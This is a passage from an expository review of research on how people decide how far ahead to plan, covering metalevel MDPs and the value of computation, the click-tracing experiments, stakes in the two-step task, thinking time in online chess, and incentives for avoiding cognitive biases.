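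Fifteen people had two seconds for each response, and another fifteen had 700 milliseconds. Both groups' first choices fitted a mixture of full planning and one-step planning, with no purely habitual component. The hurried group relied more on one-step planning. People who relied more on one-step planning also relied more on habit at the second choice, which suggests a stable difference between individuals. The groups were small, and one direct comparison between them, after unrewarded rounds, showed no difference in one-step planning. Still, time pressure reduced planning depth as it did in four-in-a-row, although the tasks were quite different and depth was measured differently.

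People may also adjust depth to the problem. Eluchans and colleagues gave people 90 puzzles on their phones. In each, they had 60 seconds to collect all the gems on a grid by tracing a path that visited no point twice. Depth here means the number of gems a person plans to collect before moving. A planner of depth n finds the shortest path through n gems, follows it and then plans again. Some puzzles can be solved by always going to the nearest gem, but in others this leads to a dead end, and solving them requires planning as many as eight gems ahead.

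The researchers compared people's paths, up to the first time they backtracked, with those of planners at each depth from 1 to 8. In every group of puzzles, people's paths best matched those of the planner with the minimum depth the puzzles required. This is evidence against the idea that people look equally far ahead in every problem. It doesn't explain how people find out what depth a puzzle needs, since that seems to require solving it. They may mentally try a short plan first and extend it when they see a dead end, or they may recognize the rough outline of a good path without tracing each alternative.

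The comparison also has a weakness. A person who solves a depth-five puzzle at the first attempt can't match a shallower planner, because no shallower planner can solve it. The results therefore partly reflect how often people succeeded. The analysis also covered only the 65 of 160 participants who had attempted at least 80 of the puzzles, and they may have been more willing than most to think hard. Research on online chess is consistent with these results, though, as players think longer in positions where planning helps more.

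Chance is another reason to stop planning early. In the task of Keramati and his co-authors, each usual transition happens 70% of the time, so a particular sequence of two happens 49% of the time, and a sequence of ten would happen less than 3% of the time. Following one such sequence far ahead is therefore a poor guide to what will happen. This applies to computers too, but they can more easily consider all the other sequences. Four-in-a-row contains no chance, and van Opheusden and his co-authors say that their model may need additional mechanisms for games that do.

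### Different searches, same moves

Suppose a player puts a third piece in a row with an empty square at each end. The opponent can block only one end, so the player wins next turn. One person might find this move by imagining the block and the winning reply, which takes three plies. Another might have learned that such rows are good and look no further than the next position. Both make the same move, so if every position were like this one, data on moves could not show which method a player used. The old dispute about chess masters is hard to resolve for the same reason.

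Other positions do separate the two players, because a learned pattern will sometimes favor a move that a deeper search would reject. With enough positions, researchers can rule out whole families of models. Van Opheusden and his co-authors compared their model with 22 alternatives. Some lacked a component, while others searched to a fixed depth, kept a fixed number of branches or estimated values by playing out simulated games. They concluded that a model needs pattern-based values, a search tree and some way of overlooking things. They chose best-first search as an economical representative of the models with these features, without claiming that people use this exact algorithm. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out people using patterns that the model lacks. The finding that depth grows with practice held up across alternative versions of the model.

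Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, measured how much the search model was missing. They trained neural networks to predict people's moves from about 9.8 million games on the mobile app, without building in any theory of planning. The best network predicted 41.7% of moves. Much of what people do in this game may therefore be unpredictable from the board alone. But on average the network gave people's actual moves about 1.35 times the probability that the search model did, so the search model lacked some regular features of human play. They used the discrepancies to propose three additions to the search model, including a bias in opening moves. Another, a change in how the model weighs defence, closed only about a tenth of the gap.

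Kuperwajs and colleagues list several open questions in their review. There is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess, and nobody knows whether findings from four-in-a-row and chess apply to other kinds of planning. They also ask how someone with limited memory should search, as opposed to someone who incurs the same small penalty for every computation. This question is pressing for best-first search, which requires the player to remember the value of every line they have set aside. That requirement fits poorly with Simon and Newell's observation that people tend to return to the starting position after each line.

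## Choosing what to think about: the click-tracing experiments and their optimal model

If every step of thought carries the same small penalty, there is a best way to search a decision tree, and a computer can find it when the tree is small. Callaway and colleagues (2022) computed this optimum and compared it with what people do. Because people's moves alone reveal little about how they searched, the researchers made them click on a future state to see what it was worth.

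### Thinking as a series of decisions

In 1968, J. E. Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good each proposed choosing computations by their expected benefit, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012). Good wanted to use the idea to control the search of chess programs.

Two decades later Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built game programs on this principle. Their 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treats each step of search as a decision, worth taking if it is likely enough to improve the move finally played. Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* describes a refined program that repeatedly performs the computation whose expected benefit most outweighs the time it takes. When no computation is worth the time, it plays the move that looks best. He tested it at Othello against a standard program that searched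 six plies deep and evaluated positions in the same way. The new program won six of eight games, which is too small a sample to show that it played better, but it examined only about 76,000 positions, roughly a sixtieth of its opponent's 4.6 million.

Russell and Wefald set out the general theory, called rational metareasoning, in 1991. Hay and colleagues then formulated the choice of computations as an MDP, and psychologists have adopted this form, the metalevel MDP. In the version that Callaway and colleagues use for planning, it has four parts:

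- A belief state b records, for each future state, either the reward found there or the fact that the planner has not looked yet.
- A computation c expands one future state. A special action, written ⊥, ends the planning.
- The transition probabilities T(b, c, b′) give the chance that an expansion reveals each possible reward.
- Each expansion brings a reward of −λ. Stopping brings the expected total of the path that looks best in b.

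Bellman's equation applies to thinking just as it does to acting. Write V(b, p) for the expected total of path p, counting the revealed rewards at face value and the unknown ones at their average. Then

Q(b, ⊥) = maxₚ V(b, p)

Q(b, c) = −λ + Σ_b′ T(b, c, b′) · max_c′ Q(b′, c′)

where c′ can be any further expansion or ⊥. The value of computation is the difference between the two:

VOC(b, c) = Q(b, c) − Q(b, ⊥)

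The value of computation (VOC) is the expected improvement in the decision if the planner performs a given computation and continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved (*Learning to select computations*, 2017). The best policy is to perform the computation with the highest VOC and stop when no computation has a positive VOC.

### Two paths and a fee for looking

Suppose two paths each hide one reward, which is equally likely to be −10, −5, +5 or +10, and each look subtracts λ = 1 point from the score. Without looking, either path is worth 0 on average. After looking at the first path, the planner takes it if its reward is positive and otherwise takes the other path, which is still worth 0 on average. The first look is therefore worth (10 + 5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3.75 points before the 1-point deduction.

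The worth of a second look depends on what the first one showed:

| First path | Expected result without a second look | Expected result with one | Gain before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| +5 | 5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| −5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After +10 the other path can't be better, and after −10 it can't be worse, so there is nothing left to find out. The best policy looks once and looks again only after +5 or −5, which happens half the time. It nets

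3.75 − 1 + ½ · (1.25 − 1) = 2.875 points

This is the VOC of the first look. A planner who always looks once nets 2.75, and one who always looks twice nets 4.375 − 2 = 2.375. If the fee rises above 1.25, a second look is no longer worthwhile, and above 3.75 the planner should choose without looking.

Whether to look again depends on the difference between the two paths' values, not on the values themselves. A lead of 10 is decisive, but with a lead of 5 another look is still worthwhile. Someone who satisfices, stopping as soon as a path is worth at least 5, therefore stops too early after +5 and looks again after −10, when it can't help. They net about 2.56 points.

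This example is small enough to work out by hand, but larger problems need an approximation. In their programs, Russell and Wefald valued each computation as though it were the last one before acting, although they showed that this assumption fails in general. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy. They prove that the optimal policy computes whenever the myopic policy does, but the myopic policy tends to stop too early because changing a planner's mind often takes more than one computation.

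For example, suppose each path hides two rewards and the first look shows −10 on path A. Path A is now worth −10 on average and path B is worth 0. One more look can at most make the paths equal, so the myopic planner stops, whatever the fee. But if a look at path B shows another −10, the paths are equal, and looking at B's second reward gains 3.75 points on average before fees. If it shows −5, the second look gains 1.25. Each case happens a quarter of the time, so this plan gains 1.25 points on average before fees and takes an average of one and a half looks. With a fee of half a point per look, the myopic planner misses an average net gain of half a point.

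If a third, unexplored path were available, even the myopic planner would keep looking, but not on path A. Another look at path A could still at best make it equal to the others, while a look at one of the others is worth 3.75. The planner would therefore prune path A after seeing its large loss, as would the algorithm of Sezener and colleagues.

### Making people click

Callaway and colleagues' task, called Mouselab-MDP, extends an older method in which people click on the cells of a table to see the payoffs of gambles. Participants chose a three-move route for a cartoon spider through a web of 17 locations and collected a gain or loss at each location it reached. As in the example above, each payoff was −10, −5, +5 or +10 with equal probability. The payoffs were hidden at first, and clicking a location revealed its payoff. Participants could click only on locations next to the start or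 next to one they had already revealed, and they had to wait three seconds between clicks. Once they began moving the spider with the arrow keys, they could not click again.

Each click represents a node expansion, and the wait gives people a reason to limit their clicks. The web has only eight routes, but people could click in more than 2.7 billion sequences, and the metalevel MDP has over four billion belief states. The clicks are therefore far more informative than the final route. The researchers charged no fee for clicking, so they had to infer each person's λ from that person's clicks.

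In the first experiment, 95 people completed 25 rounds each. They earned about 4.9 points more per round than someone clicking at random and about 0.9 less than the maximum possible with the same number of clicks. 81.5% of their clicks expanded a location on a path that was currently the best or tied for best. Random clicking does this 51.7% of the time, and the optimal policy does it between 74.6% and 100% of the time, depending on λ.

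That dependence leads to a less obvious prediction, that people who click more should stick less closely to the best path. When the cost per click is high, a modest lead is enough reason to stop, and the path currently in front is the most likely to provide one. When the cost is low, only an exceptionally good path justifies stopping early, and an unexplored path is more likely to turn out exceptional than one already known to be fairly good. Participants showed the predicted pattern (a correlation of −0.48). Part of this correlation is automatic, because every path ties for best on the first click, but a correlation of −0.35 remained after the researchers allowed for that.

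They then compared the optimal model with 48 models built from familiar shortcuts. Each used one of three search orders: best-first, breadth-first, or depth-first, in which the planner follows one path to its end before starting another. The researchers combined each order with any subset of four ways to save effort, which gives 3 × 2⁴ = 48 models. A planner could stop when a path was good enough, stop when the best path was far enough ahead of the next, drop a path whose value fell too low, or ignore everything beyond a certain depth. The researchers fitted each model to some of a person's rounds and tested it on the others, so a model with more parameters had no built-in advantage.

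Over the whole group, the optimal model predicted clicks better than any of the 48 other models. For individuals, the optimal model was best for 45 people, a version of best-first search for 41, and other models for nine. Best-first search earns almost as much per click as the optimal strategy in this environment, so either description implies efficient planning. But the near tie means that many of these people could have followed a simple rule of thumb that happened to suit the task.

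### Where the large rewards lie

A fixed rule of thumb should fail when the environment changes. The second experiment tested this with 298 people by varying where the large payoffs were in a web of four separate paths, each five steps long.

For one group, the last location on each path held +20 two times in three and −40 otherwise, while every other location held +1 or −1. The four early locations together can add or subtract at most 4 points, so a −1 at the start is not a reason to abandon the path. The planner should keep clicking along the path to its last location. If that location holds +20, the path is worth at least 16, and no other path can be worth more than 24. The optimal policy here is close to depth-first search.

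A second group could find payoffs of +20 or −20 only at the first location of each path. Four clicks reveal everything important, so the planner should compare the first locations before going further along any path, which is close to breadth-first search. A third group had the same mix of payoffs at every location, as in the first experiment, and the optimal policy was again close to best-first search.

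People's clicks changed accordingly. When the large payoffs were at the end, people's second click tended to continue along the path of the first, even after a small loss. When the large payoffs were at the start, they tended to switch to another path. When payoffs had the same range everywhere, their choice depended strongly on what the first click had revealed. In each group, whichever of the three classical search orders earned the most for the effort also predicted people's clicks best.

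This counts against the idea that people always look only at what is near. It doesn't show that they would be as far-sighted elsewhere, because participants read how payoffs were distributed, saw ten examples and practised with immediate feedback. Callaway and colleagues suggest that this practice may explain why participants attended to distant rewards, which people often neglect in everyday decisions.

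The four experiments used eight environments, and in seven of them the optimal model predicted people's clicks better than any of the 48 combinations. The exception was the uniform environment in the second experiment, where best-first search with a rule for stopping at a sufficient lead did clearly better. When the researchers gave the shortcut models stopping rules that took account of the full range of possible rewards, those models improved considerably, and the optimal model predicted best in six of the eight environments. So some of the optimal model's advantage came from stopping at the right time, which a better shortcut can also do.

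### Stopping and looking ahead unlike the model

People departed from the optimum in two systematic ways. One was in how they decided when to stop. The optimal model stops mainly when one path has a large enough lead. In the first experiment, people gave the lead only about a third of the weight that the model did (1.68 compared with 4.64). The value of the best path had a weight of 0.82 for people and 0.99 for the model.

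Carelessness doesn't fully explain this. Random errors would make people less sensitive to both quantities, yet they were almost as sensitive as the model to the value of the best path. They apparently relied too much on having found a good path and too little on whether another could still turn out better. This may be because the lead takes more work to assess. The revealed payoffs stay on the screen, but participants have to add up two paths and compare them, while judging whether one path is good takes a single sum.

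The other departure was a habit of planning forwards, though people can plan backwards when there is a good reason. In the third experiment, 291 people could click on the locations in any order. When the payoffs grew with distance, from at most 2 points on the first step to 18 on the third, they usually clicked on a final location first, as the optimal policy does.

People rarely skipped ahead without such a reason. In the environment with the same payoffs everywhere, the first and second locations along a route are equally informative, because whoever enters the first must continue to the second. The optimal model rates them equally, but people strongly preferred to click on the first. Overall, 92.4% of people's clicks were on a location whose predecessor they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% of the model's.

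In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues found the same habit in an earlier study that charged one point per click. People often followed it even when a different click was better. After a first click revealed a large gain, the optimal policy was to skip ahead to one of that path's final locations. People did this 28.9% of the time and clicked on the next step 51.5% of the time.

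In the fourth experiment, ninety-three people acted as travel agents and had to find a cheap route between two cities on a map of eleven cities, typing a city's name to see its hotel price. They looked up a city out of order only 7.2% of the time, though more often when it was more useful to do so. Their preference for searching forwards was so strong that the plain optimal model fit their behaviour less well than breadth-first search, which already searches forwards. The optimal model fit best only after the researchers added a preference for forward search to all the models, so its place among the seven successes depends on that addition.

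In the spider's web, a planner who can only search forwards does nearly as well as one who can look anywhere, so the habit does little harm. But it does show that the model is wrong to apply the same penalty, λ, to every expansion. Callaway and colleagues suggest two reasons why looking out of order might be harder for people. In everyday life, you often can't tell which situations you might reach without imagining how you would get there. And people may have mental models that run forwards, so that predicting the result of an action is easier than working out which action would have led to a given result. Both are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the misfit, so these experiments can't also confirm them. Neither reason depends on the size of the tree, so if they are right, this shortcut comes from how people represent the world and not from intractability.

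The earlier study also measured how much such departures hurt performance. About 45% of people's computations were not the best available, but on average their choices still achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value of computation. Most mistakes (65.5%) were clicks on the wrong location, which often differed little in value from the right one. Another 28.3% came from stopping too early and 6.3% from stopping too late. But small losses add up over a round, and people scored 6.54 points on average, about 70% of the optimal policy's 9.33. Of their moves, 98.6% were the best ones given what they had revealed. People varied widely, with some people's clicks having almost no value and others' coming within two percent of the maximum.

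### Whether clicking is thinking

Clicking on a spider's web differs from imagining a future because it gives people information they didn't have, whereas someone planning a familiar journey already knows, in some sense, what each stop is like. Having to click may also change how people plan. Callaway and colleagues accept this as an important limitation and offer several replies.

Researchers have long used the original method with gambles, and recent work suggests that planning and seeking information may share neural mechanisms. This makes it reasonable to compare clicks with thoughts, but it doesn't show that the two follow the same order. Better evidence for the comparison is that the main results agree with studies that used no clicks. People clicked in a best-first order, which also fits how people play four-in-a-row, and they avoided what lay beyond large losses, as in the pruning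 experiments. Their habit of searching forward also supports the comparison, because nothing in the third experiment rewarded it, so they had probably brought it from ordinary planning.

Memory is harder to deal with, because the screen shows every payoff a participant has revealed and every location they could look at next. A person planning in their head has to remember all of this, which is especially demanding in best-first search. The researchers reasonably argue that measuring people without this burden gives a useful baseline, but it can't show how well people plan when they have to rely on their own memory. They add that they studied only small problems with no element of chance.

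A later experiment, reported in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to unaided planning. People had 15 seconds to find and carry out a route through a tree of eleven states, and they could see each payoff only while looking directly at it. An eye tracker recorded their search. People again favoured promising paths, even though payoffs no longer stayed on screen as they do in the clicking task. They also looked at the first states on their routes more than once per round, which a planner with perfect memory for the tree would have no reason to do. These extra looks are a sign of the memory limit that the clicking task removes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that looking is still partly a way of gathering information, but reply that people had to add up payoffs along a path in their heads to choose which state to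 look at next.

### How a person could come by such a policy

Callaway and colleagues found the optimal policy by dynamic programming over the metalevel MDP. Nobody could do that computation in their head before choosing a three-move route, and the study does not explain how people come close to the optimal policy.

They might use a less demanding calculation. The algorithm of Sezener and colleagues, introduced above as an explanation of pruning, considers the benefit of only one further expansion at a time. Its inputs are the estimated values of the paths and the uncertainty about them, which are already in working memory. It also defines λ as the time an expansion takes multiplied by the average reward a person earns per unit of time. If an expansion takes two seconds and the person could otherwise earn half a point per second, λ is one point. People should therefore think less when they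 can earn more per unit of time.

In this account, each extra step of planning pushes the uncertain learned value at the end of a path further into the future, where discounting reduces its influence. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from two steps to three lowers the variance of a path's total from 0.66 to 0.53 times the variance of the learned value. The same reasoning explains habits. In the earlier example, exploring a path that trailed by 20 points was worth 11.5 points when its value was uncertain by 50. If practice reduces the uncertainty to 10, exploring it is worth less than a tenth of a point, and the person should just act on what they have learned. Sezener and colleagues report that their simulations reproduce this shift to habit, as well as people's shallower planning under time pressure.

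The clicking experiments count against the general idea that people judge each step of thought as if it were the last. Callaway and colleagues included a myopic model, and it generally did poorly both at earning points and at predicting people's clicks. This is not a direct test of the full algorithm, because their task had no learned values for the unexplored part of a path.

A computer could also find good strategies and teach them to people. The metalevel MDP makes this practical because it assigns a value to every possible click, so a tutor can tell a learner which click was a mistake and how many points it lost. In the two-path example, looking again after seeing +10 loses exactly one point. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) uses metalevel MDPs to develop strategies that people can understand. Consul and colleagues extended the approach to larger problems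 by splitting each one into choosing a goal and planning how to reach it. They found that people who learned the resulting strategies did better on tasks that required planning up to eight steps ahead.

The improvement with tutoring suggests that people's own strategies for larger problems fall short of what their limits allow. This doesn't show that people plan inefficiently in general, because the tutor relies on the payoffs and the cost of a click in one artificial task, while people's habits have to work in many others.

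Chen and colleagues asked whether a network of simulated neurons could learn such a policy without anyone specifying the strategy. Their network is recurrent, meaning that its activity carries over from one moment to the next and can serve as a memory. At each moment it either acts or queries a separate module, which returns a piece of information, such as the payoff at a future state and the states reachable from it. Every query incurs a small penalty. During training, the researchers adjusted the network's connections to raise its total reward, including the penalties, which is the same quantity that the optimal policy of a metalevel MDP maximizes. They then froze the connections, so any adaptation to a new problem had to come from changes in the network's activity.

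They first tested it on choices between snacks. People look more at options they are unsure about and soon stop looking at the worst of three. The network did the same. The researchers could also read from its activity an almost exact estimate of each snack's value and of the uncertainty about that value, although they had not set it up to track either.

On the eleven-state trees from the eye-tracking experiment, the network learned a search that resembled people's. It favoured promising paths and, like people, returned to states it had already queried. When the researchers added noise to its memory, it was more selective about returning to good states. Higher query costs made it stick more closely to the best path, as Callaway and colleagues had predicted from the optimal model and found in people. People often looked back from a state to the one before it, but the network did so no more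 often than chance would predict.

The network also passed information back along a path unevenly. Finding a good payoff made it more inclined to choose the state leading there, but finding a bad one did not make it less inclined, even if the alternative was also bad. An exact planner would adjust in both cases. Chen and colleagues found that this optimism had little effect on the network's choices.

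These results show that a simple learning process can produce roughly the right search without first solving the metalevel MDP. They don't yet explain how people learn it. The network practised on 15 million trees, while participants in the clicking experiments adjusted to a new environment within 25 rounds and a short introduction. People may have learned most of the policy earlier in life and needed only to adapt it. The results also don't explain why people search forward, because the researchers did not let the network query a state before querying the one that leads to it.

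## Whether higher stakes buy more planning

In the clicking experiments, researchers had to infer from people's clicks how much effort each step of thought took. Researchers can also test whether effort limits planning by changing the reward for a good decision. If people hold back because planning takes effort, they should plan more when the reward is larger, but a larger reward should make no difference if they can't help taking a shortcut.

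### The break-even stake

Suppose planning earns g more points per trial than acting from habit, and the effort is as unpleasant as losing c points. If a stake m multiplies every payoff, planning is worthwhile when

m · g > c

Suppose planning gains g = 0.1 points per unit of stake and takes effort equivalent to c = 0.2 points. At stake 1, planning gains only 0.1 points, so it isn't worth the effort. At stake 5, it gains 0.5 points for the same effort, a net gain of 0.3. The break-even stake is c/g, which here is 2.

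Taken literally, the rule implies that people switch from habit to planning all at once as the stake rises. The change will look gradual if the effort of planning, c, varies from trial to trial. For example, if c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, planning is worth the effort on 10% of trials at stake 1 and on 50% at stake 5.

The rule also predicts that higher stakes should make no difference when planning earns no more than habit, because g is then zero and multiplying it by five changes nothing. This matters because planning earned almost nothing extra in the standard task for distinguishing planning from habit.

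### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that separates model-based from model-free control. On each trial, the participant chooses between two options, A and B. A leads to one room 70% of the time and to a second room 30% of the time, and these probabilities are reversed for B. In either room, the participant chooses again between two options, each of which gives either a reward or nothing. The chances of a reward drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

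*Active inference and the two-step task* explains that the unusual transitions distinguish the strategies. As in the similar task of Keramati and colleagues, a model-free learner tends to repeat a first choice that led to a reward, even through an unusual transition, while a planner switches to the option more likely to lead back to the same room. If an unusual transition leads to a room with no reward, the model-free learner moves away from the first choice and the planner tends to stay with it.

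Researchers usually describe a person's choices as a mixture of the two strategies:

Q(a) = w · Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) · Q_habit(a)

Here Q(a) is the value of option a, and the weight w runs from 0 for pure habit to 1 for pure planning. Daw and colleagues found that both strategies influenced people's choices.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman then asked in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) whether planning earns more reward than habit. They simulated pure planners and pure habit learners and found that the two earned the same over a wide range of settings. The right first choice gains little, because each option's chance of a reward stays between 25% and 75%. For example, if the best option in one room gives a reward 60% of the time and the best in the other does so 40% of the time, the right first choice leads to a reward with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and the wrong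 one with probability 0.46. Even this small advantage is temporary, because the chances typically change by only two or three percentage points per trial, so a habit learner has time to catch up.

Kool and his co-authors traced the problem to five features of the task and built a version without them. Each trial starts on one of two screens, and each screen shows its own pair of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. The number of points available on each planet changes quickly. After a good reward on the red planet, a planner knows which ship to take from either screen, while a habit learner has to learn about each screen separately. Planning led to more points in this version, and people planned more.

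### Five times the points

*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) varied the stakes in both the original task and the redesigned one. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether that trial's points would count once or five times. The analysis covered 100 people who did the original task and 98 who did the redesigned one.

In the redesigned task, the median w rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes (d = 0.32). Here, d is the average change within people divided by the standard deviation of those changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 0.32 would mean that about 63% of people planned more at high stakes. The original task showed no reliable change (d = 0.05). These figures come from a check in which every parameter of the model could differ between low and high stakes, so the increase in w does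 not just reflect some other change in behaviour.

People doing the original task did respond to the cue. In both tasks, choices became less random at high stakes (d = 0.40 in each), meaning that people more consistently took the option they valued most. But they planned more only in the task where planning increased their reward, which a general boost in attention wouldn't explain. The original task also has chance transitions and a second choice, so planning in it may be harder as well as less rewarding. Greater difficulty would raise c, and therefore the break-even stake, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

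### Longer plans for the same pay

A year later, Kool, Gershman and Cushman, in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (2018), kept the possible rewards the same and made planning harder. On short trials, people chose one of three spaceships, each flying to a different planet. On long trials, they first chose between two space stations, each offering a choice between two of those ships. If people weigh effort against reward, they should plan less at the start of a long trial.

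They did so in all four experiments, each with about 100 people:

| Experiment | Conditions | Average w, short trials | Average w, start of long trials | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds per choice | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 10 seconds, more training | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 2 seconds, planning earned nothing extra | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 10 seconds, planning earned nothing extra | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

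People might have planned less on long trials because they could not remember which station led where. To check this, the second and fourth experiments included occasional trials with a diamond worth 200 points on one named planet, far more than people could earn on an ordinary trial. In the second experiment, 54 people made the right first choice on every diamond trial, yet they still planned less on ordinary long trials (d = 0.28). Kool and colleagues conclude that people planned less at least partly because they were unwilling to plan. The diamond trials are good evidence that these people knew which station led where, but weaker evidence that they could easily have planned on ordinary trials. On a diamond trial people are told the destination, while on an ordinary trial they have to remember which planet has been giving the most points.

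The third experiment also made the wait for a reward equally long on both kinds of trial, so impatience can't explain the drop there. In the first two experiments, where planning did pay, people earned less on long trials. They apparently gave up some money to avoid the effort.

The fourth experiment differed from the second mainly in that planning had no advantage, and w was 0.11 to 0.21 lower, depending on the choice. The break-even rule predicts a decrease, but under that rule people should have stopped planning altogether, and the average w was still 0.59. They may have been slow to notice that planning gained them nothing, or assumed that it would help because it usually does.

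It is also unclear how people know how much effort planning will take before they do it. Someone who works through the plan to find out has already made the effort. Kool and colleagues suggest that people may instead rely on a stored estimate from experience or on rough cues to difficulty.

### People who plan less or do not adjust

Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, found that people with more compulsive symptoms showed weaker model-based control in the two-step task. These people might be less able to plan, or they might be able to plan but seldom find it worthwhile. Patzelt and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations with the stakes task. According to Kool and colleagues' summary, psychiatric symptoms did not reduce the effect of higher stakes on planning, so people who generally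 planned less could still plan more when the stakes were higher.

Kool and colleagues infer that people with some disorders, such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, find planning more effortful, rather than caring less about rewards. The break-even rule alone doesn't support that inference. With the numbers above, doubling the effort raises the break-even stake from 2 to 4, and so does halving how much the person cares about points. Distinguishing the two explanations requires further assumptions about how planning increases with its net gain.

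Some groups adjust their planning little or not at all. Smid, Kool and colleagues reported in 2022 that children aged 5 to 11 planned to some extent in a version of the redesigned task but, unlike adults, did not plan more when the stakes were higher. In 2019, Bolenz, Kool and colleagues found that older adults planned less than younger ones and changed their strategy less with the circumstances. *Impaired arbitration between reward-related decision-making strategies in Alcohol Users* used the same fivefold stakes and reports that alcohol users were worse than non-users at arbitrating between the two strategies.

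A child who doesn't plan more when the stakes rise may still be weighing the effort of planning against its benefit. If planning is as unpleasant for the child as losing 0.6 points and gains 0.1 points per unit of stake, it is worthwhile only at stakes above 6, so the child is right not to plan at a stake of 5. An experiment with only two stakes can't distinguish this child from one who never considers the stakes.

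### Thinking time in online chess

Laboratory tasks like these are far simpler than most planning, and researchers disagree about how well they measure it. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) examined 12.5 million games from the website Lichess for signs that players also weigh the benefit of thinking against the time and effort it takes. The researchers did not raise the stakes in these games, but the benefit of thinking varies from one position to the next.

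To estimate that benefit, they used Stockfish, a chess program that plays above grandmaster level at the search depth they chose:

1. Find the move that Stockfish prefers after looking one ply ahead. This stands for the move a player would make with little thought.
2. Search 15 plies deep to find the best move.
3. Use the deep search to evaluate both moves, converted into the chance of winning from the resulting position.
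4. Subtract the value of the quick move from the value of the best move.

If the quick move gives a 45% chance of winning and the best move gives 60%, thinking is worth 15 percentage points. It is worth nothing if a quick search and a longer one lead to the same move.

Players spent longer on positions where thinking was worth more, under all 11 time limits studied. When the benefit of thinking rose from 0 to 40 percentage points, the average move took about 0.67 seconds longer in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting time in each case. The relationship was modestly stronger in better players. This held when the researchers replaced the one-ply search with a program trained to imitate weaker players.

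A player can't know the benefit of thinking before doing it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit a player would expect. They assumed that, for each of five candidate moves, the player starts with the value from the shallow search and some uncertainty about what a deeper search would show. As in the algorithm of Sezener and colleagues, the expected benefit is largest when the moves look close in value and the uncertainty is high. The expected benefit predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. Players even spent longer on positions where the quick move was the best, as long as a deeper search could plausibly have changed their minds.

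These estimates still rely on some information hidden from the player, because the researchers set the uncertainty about each move to the actual difference between its shallow and deep evaluations. The study is also correlational, so the time a player spends may not reflect a judgement made at the start. The player may notice a threat only after several seconds and keep thinking because of it.

*Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that in fast games between strong players, average thinking time peaked when the evaluation gap between moves was about a tenth of a pawn. A much larger gap makes the best move easy to recognize, and with no gap the choice hardly matters.

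Russek and colleagues also measured the penalty for time spent thinking, which most studies only assume. They grouped positions by the time left on the player's clock and the player's advantage on the board, then counted how often players went on to win. If using 20 seconds lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 47%, for instance, those seconds are worthwhile only if they lead to a move that makes up the loss. Each extra second lowered the chance of winning more the longer a player had already thought, and more when less time remained. Thinking time should therefore rise with the benefit of thinking but level off, as it did in the games. However, players adjusted to the time remaining less than they should have by this calculation.

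### A month's income for a right answer

The chess and spaceship results might suggest that people could avoid most errors if the stakes were high enough. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, though their questions were about judgement and reasoning, not multi-step planning. Each student first answered two questions with no bonus, then two of another kind with a possible bonus of either $1.30 or $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

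The ordinary bonus had almost no effect on how long students took, but the large one increased response times by about 40%. Yet in five of the six tasks, they made errors about as often with the large bonus as with the ordinary one. Error rates with the large bonus ranged from 40% to 90%. The sample was large enough to rule out improvements of more than 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. A group of 68 researchers and students had predicted much bigger improvements.

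One of the five tasks described a disease that affects 1% of women and a test that detects 80% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. It asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have the disease. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with the disease and 95 without it test positive, so the answer is 8 in 103, or just under 8%. Most students gave much higher answers. Someone who doesn't see that the 1% matters can think longer about the 80% without getting closer to the answer.

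The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, where scores rose by about 0.2 standard deviations with the large bonus. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The right answer is 5, but the answer that comes to mind is 10, which would make the total 120. Anyone who checks can see the mistake and correct it with simple arithmetic.

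Enke and colleagues suggest that higher stakes make people rely less on intuition, but that some problems require a way of thinking that people lack. Another of their tasks supports this. Students had to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule. They got 14% of answers right when the rule concerned numbers and colours, and 57% when it concerned the drinking age in a bar, although the logic was the same. Putting the problem in familiar terms helped far more than multiplying the bonus by 100.

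The break-even rule fits these results if g is the gain from putting more effort into strategies a person already has. In the redesigned two-step task, people had learned where each ship went, so they only had to use what they knew. Chess players know the rules and can look further ahead. A student who doesn't know how to combine the two percentages gains nothing by trying harder, however large the bonus. The students tried harder anyway, perhaps because nobody told them whether their answers were right, while people in the two-step task saw the result of every choice.

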